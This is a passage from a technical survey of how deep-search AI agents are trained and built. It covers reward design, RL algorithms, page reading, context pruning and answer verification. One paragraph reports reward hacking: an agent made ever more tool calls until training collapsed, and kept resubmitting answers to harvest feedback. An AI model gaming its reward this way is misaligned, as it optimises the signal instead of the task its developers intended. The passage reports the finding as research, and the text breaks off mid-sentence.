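Even with a perfect judge, GRPO applies the same advantage to every step of an attempt. Suppose an agent identifies the right video-game series after 40 tool calls, then misreads the list of release dates and names the wrong game. Training makes the misreading less likely, but it also makes the 40 useful calls less likely. If another agent searches badly and guesses the right game, training makes its bad searches more likely.

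With enough attempts, some of this averages out, because good searches lead to right answers more often than bad ones do. But long attempts take a lot of compute, and a group usually has only a few of them. *KnowGPO* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the sort of error that can survive training. An agent trained with ordinary GRPO reached the right answer, kept searching for four more turns and replaced it with a wrong one. The final score was zero, with nothing to indicate that the agent had earlier been right.

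### Rewards for more than the answer

Repeated searching is easy to measure, so one way to reduce it is to penalise it. *DeepDive* (2025) combines a strict reward for correct answers with a penalty based on how similar the queries in an attempt are. Similarity ranges from 0, when the queries have nothing in common, to 1, when they are all identical. The penalty discourages the agent from resending a failed query, but different wording is only a rough sign of progress, because an agent may need three queries that differ only by a date and can also follow a wrong lead through ten very different ones.

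Luo and colleagues reward partial progress instead. They divide each question into sub-goals, such as identifying an intermediate person or place, with weights that add up to 1. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\mathrm{final}} + 0.3\,R_{\mathrm{sub}},$$

where $R_{\mathrm{final}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\mathrm{sub}}$ is the total weight of the sub-goals that the agent reached. They describe their aim as raising reward density, which is the reward earned per unit of trajectory length.

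Partial credit can matter more than the factor of 0.3 suggests. If all eight attempts fail, but two reach half of the sub-goals by weight and the rest reach none, the rewards are 0.15 for those two and 0 for the other six. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58, the same as if two attempts had been right. On the hardest questions, where every attempt fails, the agent therefore learns entirely from the sub-goals, and badly chosen ones could mislead it.

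Luo and colleagues also give hints to agents that get stuck. If an attempt is still going after five turns, the software inserts search queries that a stronger model prepared in advance. The full method scored 23.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 21.4% without the sub-goal reward and 20.1% without the hints. Both seem to help, though much less than the imitation stage did.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeSeeker*, require evidence for partial credit. When they write a question, they also save a list of the facts that lead to its answer. After each attempt, a model checks which of those facts the agent established. A fact counts only if the pages or search results contained evidence for it, so mentioning it in a query or asserting it from memory earns nothing. The extra reward is

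$$R_{\mathrm{proc}} = \min\{0.10\,n_{\mathrm{chain}} + 0.20\,c\,n_{\mathrm{answer}},\ 0.50\},$$

where $n_{\mathrm{chain}}$ is the number of intermediate facts established, $n_{\mathrm{answer}}$ is the number that directly support the answer, and $c$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not. Suppose a question has four intermediate facts and one that supports the answer, and a right answer is worth 1. An agent that establishes everything and answers correctly gets 1.5. A lucky guess with no evidence gets 1.0, and a wrong answer after three intermediate facts gets 0.3. Guessing still pays, but it pays less than finding the evidence.

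That reward still gives one total to the whole attempt. KnowGPO goes further and gives credit to individual steps. A model first lists the facts that the answer depends on, and another model notes which of them each new search result establishes. The method then compares steps from different attempts that started with the same facts in hand. A step's own reward is the number of new facts it adds, and its advantage $A^S$ shows how that compares with the other steps in its group. The advantage used in training combines this with the ordinary advantage $A^E$ for the whole attempt:

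$$A = 0.7\,A^E + 0.3\,A^S.$$

Suppose two attempts have both identified the right video-game series and established nothing else. In one, the agent opens a list of release dates and learns which game came out in 1992. In the other, it searches for the record book again and learns nothing. These steps earn rewards of 1 and 0, which give them step advantages of 1 and −1. If both attempts eventually fail, each with an overall advantage of −0.58, the combined advantage is about −0.1 for the useful step and about −0.7 for the useless one, so training hardly discourages the useful step.

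Other methods also credit individual steps, but they rely on weaker signs of progress. GiGPO compares steps at which agents saw nearly the same search results. When Chen and colleagues examined attempts at 500 questions, they could match only 51.8% of steps this way, compared with 97.8% when they matched steps by the facts known. IGPO rewards any step that raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, but that probability can rise without the model finding better evidence.

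He and colleagues train the agent to reconsider its answers. During reinforcement learning, it can submit an answer, see the answer's F1 score and continue searching if the score is low. The final score shrinks with every submission, so a correct answer earns a higher score if it comes early. In tests the agent gets a single submission and no feedback, so the method helps only if the agent has learned to question an answer without being told it's wrong.

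PrimeSeeker, KnowGPO and WebSeer all come with a comparison against reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, starting from the same imitation-trained model.

| Study and test | After imitation | Reward for final answer only | With the added signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, average of five benchmarks | 49.1% | 49.3% | 52.1% |
| Chen and colleagues (KnowGPO), average of four | 32.3% | 37.0% | 40.8% |
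| He and colleagues, HotpotQA | 68.8% | 67.3% | 70.9% |
| He and colleagues, SimpleQA | 76.2% | 76.0% | 78.9% |

Rewarding only the final answer helped clearly in one study and did almost nothing in the other two. In Peng and colleagues' study, it lowered accuracy on three of the five benchmarks. Their evidence reward improved on imitation in all five, but on BrowseComp-ZH it reached only 42.3%, while the final-answer reward reached 47.5%. Training was short, at 64 updates with four attempts per question, and often none of the four attempts succeeds. The final-answer reward might do better with longer training.

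Chen and colleagues ran KnowGPO with the weight on step credit set to zero, which by their formula makes it ordinary GRPO. Its scores still differed from those of their GRPO run by about one point on three benchmarks and by six on the newer version of xBench-DeepSearch. Chance differences between runs are a more likely explanation than their suggestion that grouping the steps helps on its own, because the groups shouldn't affect training when the weight is zero. KnowGPO's gains over GRPO of 5.9 points on BrowseComp-ZH and 5.2 on GAIA are therefore fairly convincing, but its two-point gains on both versions of xBench-DeepSearch are not.

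The best evidence on this point comes from He and colleagues, who repeated the training with three random seeds. Accuracy on HotpotQA averaged 70.7% with feedback and 67.3% without it, and each method varied by only about one point between runs. But HotpotQA is much easier than BrowseComp, so the gain may not be the same size there.

Step credit also requires knowing the intermediate facts. This is easy for questions built backwards from an answer, because the facts are already recorded. KnowGPO needs at least one successful attempt at each question to fill in its list of facts, so it can't use questions that no available agent can solve. Checking the steps adds little time because it can run while the agent makes its next attempts.

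Each addition to the reward can give the agent something else to exploit. When He and colleagues removed their penalty for very long outputs, the agent made more and more tool calls to slightly improve its chance of a right answer. Its attempts eventually exceeded the context limit, and training collapsed. When they stopped reducing the reward for repeated submissions, the agent kept submitting answers to get feedback, and its accuracy fell.

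### Choosing the algorithm and the prompt

GRPO is the usual choice, but both controlled studies found a better alternative. Xu and colleagues compared it with two older algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO. REINFORCE uses each attempt's reward directly, without comparing attempts. PPO trains a second model to predict the reward and uses that prediction as the baseline.

| Algorithm | Accuracy, 7B model | Searches per question, 7B model | Accuracy, 3B model |
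|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 43.7% | 1.35 | 32.8% |
| GRPO | 43.3% | 1.44 | 31.5% |
| PPO | 42.2% | 1.97 | 29.7% |

REINFORCE and GRPO differ only slightly in accuracy for the larger model. Stability is the better reason to prefer REINFORCE, since GRPO runs often collapsed. Xu and colleagues attribute the collapses to the group average, which they think is too noisy when attempts at the same question vary a lot.

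Wan and colleagues' results point to a different cause. Their preferred algorithm, RLOO, also compares attempts at the same question, but it subtracts the average reward of the other attempts and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With two right attempts out of eight, a right one gets $1 - 1/7 = 0.86$ and a wrong one $0 - 2/7 = -0.29$. RLOO also uses only attempts by the current model, whereas GRPO keeps learning from attempts by a slightly older version. RLOO did better than GRPO in their tests, but a variant of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation did no better than the original. Wan and colleagues therefore attribute RLOO's advantage to its use of attempts by the current model only. If group averages were the main problem, RLOO should have done badly too. The two studies use different questions and search tools, though, so both explanations could be partly right.

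Xu and colleagues also found that a prompt telling the agent to search or answer straight away worked better than one requiring it to write out its reasoning first. Average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 42.2% for the larger model, and training was more stable. With the reasoning prompt, the agent eventually filled its output with empty or repetitive thoughts. But the direct prompt did worse on two of the four sets of multi-step questions. These agents make only one or two searches per question, so the result is weak evidence against written reasoning in an agent that makes 75 tool calls and must track several candidates.

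Wan and colleagues made a small model much more accurate, mainly through better training choices. They changed the reward and the algorithm, added harder questions, removed faulty ones and selected the rest by difficulty. They also let the agent continue after a malformed tool call at test time. Average accuracy over ten benchmarks rose from 61.4% to 71.1%, with 1.2 points of the gain coming from the test-time change. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 26.2% to 49.2%, but on BrowseComp it rose only from 1.9% to 6.2%. Their agent could take at most ten turns, which is probably too few for most BrowseComp questions however well the agent is trained.

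## Searching, opening pages and extracting evidence

At each step of a search, from writing the query to extracting a passage, the model makes some of the choices and the harness makes others. MiroThinker-1.7, an open agent that its developer MiroMind describes in *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), is an example of this division. It has one tool for searching, another for fetching a page and extracting information from it, and others for running code and moving files.

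### Writing a query and choosing a page

Agents rarely send the whole question to a search engine. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents write queries shorter than the user's prompt but longer than the two to four words people typically type. As a search goes on, the queries become more specific about dates, places and names, and reuse more words from earlier results. In the video-game run, for example, the agent can only search for the name "Series A" after a result has mentioned it. But if the agent settles on the wrong series, its new queries can keep returning pages about that series because they reuse words from those pages.

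Most real search sessions are much shorter than those in benchmarks. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) covers 14.44 million search requests that agents sent to a research search service. Over 90% of multi-turn sessions had ten steps or fewer.

After a search, the agent decides whether to open any of the results. The snippets are sometimes enough to answer the question. In *Fetch-then-Explore*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a search tool but no way to open a page, and the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still answered 62.0% of 200 BrowseComp questions. It made an average of 101 searches per question, compared with 67 when it had the best page-reading tools.

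The usual mistake is to open pages that don't help. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on the same questions with the same tools. Tongyi DeepResearch opened 3.8 pages per question, and about half were relevant. On about a third of the questions where it opened pages, none was relevant. The three largest models opened fewer than two pages per question, and about 80% or more of those were relevant. Liu and Zhu suggest having the harness check a page's snippet before letting the agent open it.

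### Fetching the page and extracting the passage

A fetch can fail because a site blocks automated visitors or the page no longer exists. MiroThinker first tries Jina, a page-reading service, and falls back on other page readers if that fails. The model can also get the request wrong, for instance by inventing a tool or misnaming a parameter. MiroThinker's harness corrects such mistakes before it runs the call.

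These repairs matter because a poor fit with the harness can account for part of a model's low score. Liu and Zhu's harness required each search query to be a single piece of text, but Tongyi DeepResearch sent a list. The harness rejected 11.3% of the model's search calls before they reached the search engine.

When a call can't be repaired, the agent needs to see the error message. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* by having the harness hide old error messages. The share of attempts to open a page that failed rose from 18.6% to 22.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 20.4% to 24.6% for a 9-billion-parameter model.

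In MiroThinker, a smaller model condenses the page around the information the main model specifies, so the main model never receives the full page. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) includes a typical prompt for this job, which calls for an explanation of why the passage is relevant, excerpts close to the original wording, and a short summary. The excerpts let the agent compare the summary with the page's content.

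The smaller model summarizes each page for the current request only, though. Suppose the agent requests the games' release years from a page that also mentions the fourth game's Chinese dub. The summary will probably leave out the dub. If the agent needs that detail ten steps later to rule out Series A, it has no record that a page it already fetched contains it.

Liu and colleagues tested several ways of reading pages while keeping the search tool and the rest of the harness the same.

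| What the agent can do | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read snippets only | 27.5% | 37.5% | 62.0% |
| Get the part of the page that best matches its request | 30.5% | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Get a summary by another model | 37.5% | 48.0% | 64.0% |
| Open one page at a time and search within it | 42.0% | 50.5% | 66.0% |
| Save whole pages to files, then search and read them | 44.5% | 52.5% | 70.5% |

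The last row is the paper's own method, Fetch-then-Explore. A fetch saves the whole page to a file outside the context and returns only a short record with the file's name and length. The agent can then search one file or all of them for a word, or read up to 200 lines at a time. With this method, the agent returned to 12 to 20% of its pages after looking at something else, compared with 3 to 10% with the other methods.

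The order is the same for all three models, which is good evidence that summaries lose something. But each score is the best of three runs, and the lead over opening one page at a time is only 4 to 9 questions out of 200. It is harder to explain why accuracy fell by 5 points, or 10 questions, when Liu and colleagues stopped the smallest model from searching all its files at once, since the model had used that feature on only about 15 questions. They acknowledge that some of the drop may come from the agent wasting calls on requests that the harness rejected.

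Summaries did about as well as saved files on WideSearch, where the agent fills in large tables from many pages. The agent can also write the summaries itself instead of relying on a separate model. In *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026), which covers questions with images, this scored about 2 points higher on average and was 28.5% faster on the same hardware.

### What stays in the context

The agent adds each extracted passage to its context, which soon fills up. Liu and Zhu found that search snippets took up 66 to 85% of the context and opened pages only 2 to 16%. Their snippets were long, at up to 512 tokens each, but dropping old search results probably still saves far more space than opening fewer pages.

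MiroThinker keeps every thought and tool call but only the five latest observations. At step $t$, the model sees

$$C_t = \{(T_i, A_i, \Phi_t(O_i))\}_{i=1}^{t-1}, \qquad \Phi_t(O_i) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{Trunc}_L(O_i) & \text{if } i \ge t-5,\\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $T_i$, $A_i$ and $O_i$ are the thought, tool call and observation from step $i$. $\mathrm{Trunc}_L$ cuts an observation to at most $L$ tokens, and $\varnothing$ means the harness leaves the observation out.

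Suppose the agent opens the list of games at step 3 and writes, "The second game came out in 1992." At step 12, its context still contains that thought and the call that opened the page, but only the observations from steps 7 to 11. If it now needs the year of the fifth game, it has to fetch the page again or guess. It may not go back to the page, because its earlier thought mentions only the second game.

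MiroMind says that the five-observation limit reduces accuracy only negligibly. Zhang and colleagues tested the same limit on a range of models and found that its effect varies a lot.

| Model and test | All observations | Five latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, BrowseComp-Plus | 62.9% | 74.6% | +11.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, BrowseComp-Plus | 79.4% | 79.5% | +0.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, BrowseComp-Plus | 80.7% | 79.6% | −1.1 |
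| GPT-OSS-120B, xBench-DeepSearch | 70.0% | 78.0% | +8.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GAIA | 72.8% | 68.0% | −4.8 |

Zhang and colleagues think that old pages distract weaker models, while stronger ones can ignore them and still use a page when it matters. The models they examined did pay little attention to old observations. The gains were also smaller with a weak search engine, which seldom found useful pages. But a model's accuracy only roughly predicts whether the rule will help. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max already scored 80.5% on BrowseComp-Plus with everything visible, and it still gained 3.8 points with the rule. The loss on GAIA is at most eight questions, since only 166 GAIA questions have published answers.

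An average change near zero can also result from gains and losses that cancel out. For GPT-OSS-120B on BrowseComp-Plus, the rule corrected about as many answers as it spoiled, while for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B it corrected about three for every one it spoiled. When the rule spoiled an answer, the agent typically spent many extra steps searching for pages it had already seen. Zhang and colleagues' harness stores those pages so that the agent can reopen them, and the rule might spoil more answers in a harness that doesn't.

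Other developers have combined the rule with restarts or summaries. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that keeping five observations raised the model's search score from 55.3% to 62.0%. The score reached 75.9% when the harness also restarted the context by clearing the whole history of tool calls each time it grew too long. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 35.0% on BrowseComp with everything visible, 43.8% with only the latest observations, and 48.2% with those plus a summary. For another model, adding the summary raised the BrowseComp score but slightly lowered scores on two other tests.

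The agent can also manage its own record. The agent in *LongSeeker* (2026) learned in training when to keep or prune parts of its context, and scored 61.5% on BrowseComp. It pruned cautiously early in a search, when it is hard to know what will matter later. In *Struct-Searcher* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent draws a graph that links each piece of evidence to the hypotheses it supports or refutes. In the video-game run, the fourth game's dub would get a "refutes" link to Series A, so the conflict would be hard to overlook. But a single refuting link rules out a hypothesis, so one wrong page could eliminate the right answer. The tests use questions with images, and it isn't clear how much the graph would help with text alone.

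### Clicking, typed functions and a command line

MiroThinker converts web pages to text before reading them. This works for articles, but it can lose the buttons and forms that an agent needs to search a site's own archive. Researchers have tried three other ways of giving agents access to the web.

| Interface | Example of a request | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking and scrolling | Scroll down | A text listing of what is on the page |
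| Typed functions | Get directions from this hotel to that museum | Time, distance and route as separate fields |
| Command line | Search the stored pages for "Premier League" | Matching content, with links to related tables and sections |

In *BrowserAgent*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to click, scroll, type and switch tabs like a person. It learned first from 5,300 examples made with GPT-4.1 and then from its own successful attempts, without reinforcement learning. At each step it receives only the current page, its past actions and a list of conclusions it has written down.

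On six question sets, using an offline copy of Wikipedia, BrowserAgent averaged 40.7% by exact match, compared with 34.8% for Search-R1. The agents also differ in their training, their memory and the number of steps they can take, so the comparison doesn't show that clicking is better than searching. In a smaller test, removing BrowserAgent's list of conclusions lowered its average accuracy from 39.2% to 34.8%. Keeping the list but allowing only 6 steps instead of 30 lowered it to 34.2%. Most of the advantage over Search-R1 may therefore come from the list and longer runs.

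Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* that websites should offer functions with defined inputs and outputs, which an agent can call from a short program it writes. In one of their examples, a traveller wants hotels in Anchorage ranked by total distance to several museums. An agent with a directions function looped over every hotel and museum and added up the distances. An agent that clicked through the map site instead plotted a single route through all the museums and used its length, which answered a different question without any visible error.

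In another example, the agent had to choose seven kinds of furniture within a $1,000 budget. The clicking agent picked items one at a time until it ran out of money, and left some categories empty. The agent with typed functions compared whole combinations.

Jiang and colleagues wrote functions for more than ten websites and report that their agent completed all of more than 100 complex tasks. They chose the sites themselves, and they describe a comparison with a clicking agent for only two of the tasks. Their results show what is possible when the right functions exist, but in deep search the answer may be on an obscure site that nobody has written functions for. They accept that coverage will be incomplete at first and expect outside developers to fill some of the gaps. When no function fits, the agent can go back to clicking.

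*WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent commands that work on any site. One command searches the web and stores the top pages, and others search the stored pages, read part of one, or press a button on the live site. Using fixed rules and no language model, software converts each page into labelled pieces that keep a price linked to its product, for example, or a search box to its label. Because the software fetches the top results in advance, the agent finds out immediately which pages failed to load.

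Kim and colleagues tested this interface and three alternatives with the same model on six benchmarks, and theirs scored highest on all six. On WideSearch it scored 78.2%, against 74.5% for Fetch-then-Explore, and on SealQA, where search results conflict, it scored 72.0% against 66.5%. Both cost about 6 cents per question. The gap was much larger on WebArena-Verified, where the agent has to operate websites, at 67.9% against 26.4%. A hybrid with browser tools scored 57.8% there. Fetch-then-Explore was built for reading pages, so its low score on WebArena-Verified is weak evidence about how well it searches.

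This is the strongest evidence for any of the three designs, because the model stays the same and only the interface changes. But the tests don't include BrowseComp, so the benefit for questions that need dozens of searches is uncertain. The stored pages should help with long runs. When Kim and colleagues added up to 400 irrelevant pages, their agent's cost stayed roughly level, while the cost of Fetch-then-Explore more than doubled because the agent kept listing all its files.

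### Good searching and long searching

The last step is deciding what to search for next, or whether to stop. Liu and Zhu studied this decision in the most detail. They used BrowseComp-Plus because its makers marked the "gold evidence", the documents in its fixed collection that contain the answer. They gave all six agents the same search engine, tools and limit of 128 turns.

| Agent | Accuracy | Gold evidence found | Searches per question (median) | Queries per turn | Near-repeats of the last query |
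|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 | 1.87 | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 | 1.01 | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 | 1.49 | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 | 1.74 | 0.4% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 | 1.00 | 1.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 | 1.00 | 5.0% |

The agent that searched least did best, and the one that searched most did worst. Success depended on finding the evidence. On the 366 questions where only some agents found gold evidence, those that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. All the agents used the same search engine, so the difference in what they found must come from their queries.

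In five of the six agents, more than half of the errors happened because the agent never found any gold evidence. Usually it hadn't even found a document on the right topic, which suggests it was following the wrong idea from the start. Kimi K2.6 was the exception, since it had found gold evidence in 52% of the questions it got wrong. Although Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have almost the same accuracy, DeepSeek would benefit more from better queries, and Kimi from making better use of what it finds.

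Agents tended to find useful evidence early, with about half of the relevant documents from their first 25 searches appearing in the first five. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as those that ended in a right one, and most of the extra searches found nothing new. Liu and Zhu estimate that a limit of 20 searches would preserve 86 to 92% of each agent's right answers. The estimate assumes that an agent forced to stop would give the same answer it eventually gave, so the real loss could be larger.

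They also report that 77.5 to 93.6% of searches added no new evidence. This probably overstates how many searches were wasted, because the benchmark marks documents that are relevant to the question, so a search that rules out a wrong candidate may count as adding nothing. In the video-game run, the page that rules out Series A is the most useful one the agent opens, but it would probably be unmarked.

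Repeated queries are a clearer sign that a search is going badly. gpt-oss-120b sent nearly the same query twice in a row 5.0% of the time, far more often than any other agent. When Liu and Zhu compared agents on the same question, those that repeated queries more were less likely to find gold evidence. The link was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for general differences between agents, so repetition may mostly be a habit of weak searchers. Sending several different queries in one turn was associated with better results even after that adjustment. Frequent changes of direction made no difference by themselves.

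Long searches are more often a result of failure than its cause, because the agent keeps searching when it hasn't found the answer. Extra searching can also improve accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues hid old observations from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it made 53.5 more tool calls per question and its accuracy rose by 11.7 points.

The ranking also depends on the setup. gpt-oss-120b scored 38.0% in Liu and Zhu's study but 79.4% on the same benchmark in Zhang and colleagues' harness, which used a search engine designed for agents and allowed up to 500 turns. The difference can't be due to the search engine alone, because the smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored 48.0% when Zhang and colleagues tested it with the search engine that Liu and Zhu used. A model that writes poor queries in one harness may do much better in another.

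Liu and Zhu repeated part of the study on the live web with four agents and 200 BrowseComp questions. GLM 5.1 again came first, scoring 64.0% with the fewest calls, about 65 per question. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 61.5% with 81 calls per question. The live web has no marked documents, so a language model judged whether each agent had found enough evidence, which makes this check less reliable than the main study.

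The best way to search varied by question. GLM 5.1 tends to pick a candidate early and check it, while Kimi K2.6 tries many possibilities. One question required identifying the author of a 2020 article. GLM 5.1 worked out who had interviewed the author and found the right name in 19 turns. Kimi K2.6 guessed at other details, including the game Animal Crossing, and made 90 searches without finding the author.

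On another question, the clues described a US state and the answer was a bird. Kimi K2.6 went through one state after another until it reached Idaho, and it correctly answered "mountain bluebird" after 37 searches. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and interpreted every remaining clue to fit. After 38 searches, it incorrectly answered "Himalayan monal".

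## Checking claims and answers against sources

An agent that settles on Uttarakhand when the clues describe Idaho can still recover if it checks each clue against a source before answering. Checking usually takes less work than searching. Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many tasks are easier to check than to solve. For example, a Sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates, but a finished grid is quick to check.

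### When checking is cheaper than finding

The 1992 video game is hard to find but easy to check. Zeng and colleagues measured this difference in effort by counting the tool calls that three models made to produce an answer and then to check one.

| Benchmark | GLM-4.5: find / check | K2: find / check | Qwen3-2507: find / check |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 75.3 / 18.0 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 32.4 / 11.3 |
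| BrowseComp-ZH | 48.3 / 9.0 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 18.8 / 9.7 |
| GAIA | 17.4 / 10.6 | 6.2 / 5.8 | 9.7 / 7.9 |

On BrowseComp, checking an answer takes GLM-4.5 about a quarter as much effort as finding one. On GAIA, checking takes GLM-4.5 more than half as much effort as finding, and it takes K2 almost as much. This makes sense because checking a GAIA answer often means repeating most of the steps that led to it. In the astronaut question, for example, a verifier has to compare the time that every member of the group spent in space, just as the agent did. On xBench-DeepSearch, Zeng and colleagues judged finding and checking to be about equally hard, so they didn't use a verifier there.

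The counts measure effort, not accuracy, since a verifier can make 18 tool calls and still accept a wrong answer. They also understate the effort needed to find a right answer, because most of GLM-4.5's attempts at BrowseComp questions ended in a wrong one.

### Answers that are hard to check

Suppose a question asks for every game in a series that has a Chinese dub. A verifier can easily check each game on the agent's list, but to check that the list is complete, it has to look for games the agent missed, which amounts to repeating the search. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking short answers and acknowledges that sets of answers may need a different one.

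Claims that something doesn't exist have the same problem. No single page proves that no game in a series has a Chinese dub, though one counterexample would refute it, and a search that returns nothing may have used the wrong words. *FALCA* (2026) describes a second agent, the falsifier, that tries to refute each candidate answer. If the candidate is "not found", the falsifier is instructed to search aggressively for a counterexample and not to accept the candidate merely because searches return nothing. For other answers, it looks for refuting evidence before supporting evidence, and it must open a page before rejecting a candidate, because a snippet may leave out something important.

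A question with a short answer can also contain a claim of this kind. "The first game with a Chinese dub" implies that no earlier game had one. If the game is the fifth in its series, the verifier can settle this by checking the previous four. A researcher's earliest publication is harder to check because there may be no complete list. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this as an example of a question where an agent might rely on an incomplete secondary source and give the wrong paper.

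More than one answer may fit every clue in a question. Zhao and colleagues found faults in 10 of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, and several of the 10 had more than one right answer. One asks for a book about an addictive substance made from a flower. The book's author sold a collection after 2000, and two people with the same surname paid for the purchase. Barbara Hodgson wrote two books that fit, but the answer key listed only one. A verifier that checks the clues would correctly accept either book.

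### Checking one clue at a time

A single confidence score for the whole answer can be misleading, because a wrong answer may fit most of the clues and look good overall. Zhao and colleagues have a model split the question into separate requirements first. The verifier then searches for evidence on each one and labels it supported, contradicted or not found. If the question has $m$ requirements, the answer's score is

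$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if requirement $i$ is supported and 0 otherwise. In the video-game run, Series A meets three of the five requirements, so it scores 0.6. The photographer clue gets the label "not found", and the dub clue gets "contradicted".

BrowseComp-Plus questions have about 13 requirements on average, while those in the other three benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used have three or four. Splitting the questions into requirements seems reliable, since 59 of 60 sampled questions kept their original meaning. In the other, a model turned "nominated twice for a writing award" into one statement about a nomination for an award and another about a nomination for a second award.

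Zhao and colleagues also reviewed 266 of the verifier's labels by hand and agreed with 256. In five of the ten mistakes, the verifier failed to find support for a right answer, and in the other five it wrongly passed a requirement for a wrong answer. The sample covers only ten right and ten wrong answers, but it shows how convincing a wrong answer can be. The verifier marked 43% of the requirements as supported for GPT-5-mini's wrong answers and 81% for Gemini 3 Flash's.

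It seldom found a contradiction, even for wrong answers (3 of 60 labels for GPT-5-mini and 3 of 83 for Gemini 3 Flash). Most of the warning signs were requirements for which it found no evidence. When Zhao and colleagues used the scores to choose among four attempts at each BrowseComp-Plus question, GPT-5-mini got 60.5% right, compared with 49.5% from a single attempt. When they counted "not found" as a pass, accuracy fell to 50.5%.

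"Not found" can also mean that the verifier couldn't read the right page. One question depended on which countries had the most mammography machines per person in 2023. The answer, Finland, was correct, but the OECD's page opens with figures for 2022, and a reader has to click a control to see those for 2023. The click doesn't change the page's address, so a verifier that only fetches pages can't retrieve the 2023 figures. Missing evidence is therefore a weak reason to reject an answer outright, though it is a good reason to prefer another candidate with more support.

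Evidence can also be about the wrong person. One BrowseComp-Plus question was about an article whose author had supposedly won the AIA Henry Adams Medal for architecture. The verifier found the article and a medal winner with the same name, but nothing to show that they were the same person, so it labelled the requirement "not found". Zhao and colleagues confirmed that they were two different people. The question writers had confused them, and a less careful verifier would have made the same mistake.

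### What agents usually get wrong

Checking 13 requirements takes a lot of searching. DeepVerifier, by Wan, Fang and colleagues, instead examines how the agent reached its answer and checks the steps most likely to be wrong.

To find out which steps those are, they ran the open agent Cognitive Kernel-Pro, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, on 90 questions from the WebAggregatorQA benchmark. It got about half right. Two annotators then compared each failed attempt with a person's solution and noted every point where the agent had gone wrong. Their merged notes contained 555 error points, about twelve per failed attempt, which they sorted into five classes with thirteen subclasses.

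| Class | Typical errors |
|---|---|
| Finding sources | Consulting the wrong evidence, relying on generic searches |
| Reasoning | Concluding too early, misreading evidence, stating things that no source supports |
| Understanding the problem | Misreading the instructions, drifting away from the original goal |
| Actions | Using the wrong tool, sending a malformed request |
| Running out of steps | Continuing an unproductive search until the limit, often after an early mistake |

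Errors in finding sources were the most common, followed by errors in reasoning. Liu and Zhu likewise found that missing evidence was the main cause of errors for most agents.

The exact number of errors is uncertain. On average, 63% of one annotator's error points matched the other's, and the merged list includes points that only one of them noted. Using a person's solution as the standard may also have made some harmless detours look like mistakes. But DeepVerifier uses the list only as a guide to what to look for, so a few doubtful entries probably don't matter much.

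### How DeepVerifier checks an answer

DeepVerifier works in five steps. Suppose the agent in the video-game run has stopped early and answered "Series A II".

| Step | What happens | In the video-game run |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize | A model lists the sources that the agent visited at each step and what it learned from them | A list of games puts the second game in 1992; a snippet mentions Mandarin voices in the fifth |
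| Match | It compares the agent's behaviour with the known types of failure | The agent never looked at the fourth game's languages: it concluded too early |
| Ask | It writes at most three yes-or-no questions, each tied to a source | Does the language list for the fourth game include Chinese audio? |
| Answer | A second agent looks up the answers, using web search, screenshots or code | Yes |
| Score | A judge rates the original answer from 1 (completely incorrect) to 4 (completely correct) | 1 |

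A score of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection. The summary is necessary because the trajectories averaged 8.2 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once. But the later steps depend on what the summary includes. If it leaves out a doubtful inference, the questions probably won't address it. Three questions also can't cover every clue in a typical BrowseComp problem, so DeepVerifier has to pick the right clues to check.

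Wan, Fang and colleagues tested the verifier on Cognitive Kernel-Pro's answers to 90 GAIA questions that require web browsing. They compared it with two reduced versions. The first had no web access, so it judged each answer from the record of the attempt. The second was an agent that could search the web but had no list of suspected errors or targeted questions to guide it.

The paper reports the results as precision and recall. Here, precision is the share of rejected answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejected. These percentages are enough to work out the actual counts. The version without web access had 100% precision, so it never rejected a right answer. It caught 14.29%, or one-seventh, of the wrong ones, and its only mistakes were the other six-sevenths. Its overall accuracy was 60%, which means 36 mistakes in 90 verdicts. If $W$ is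 the number of wrong answers,

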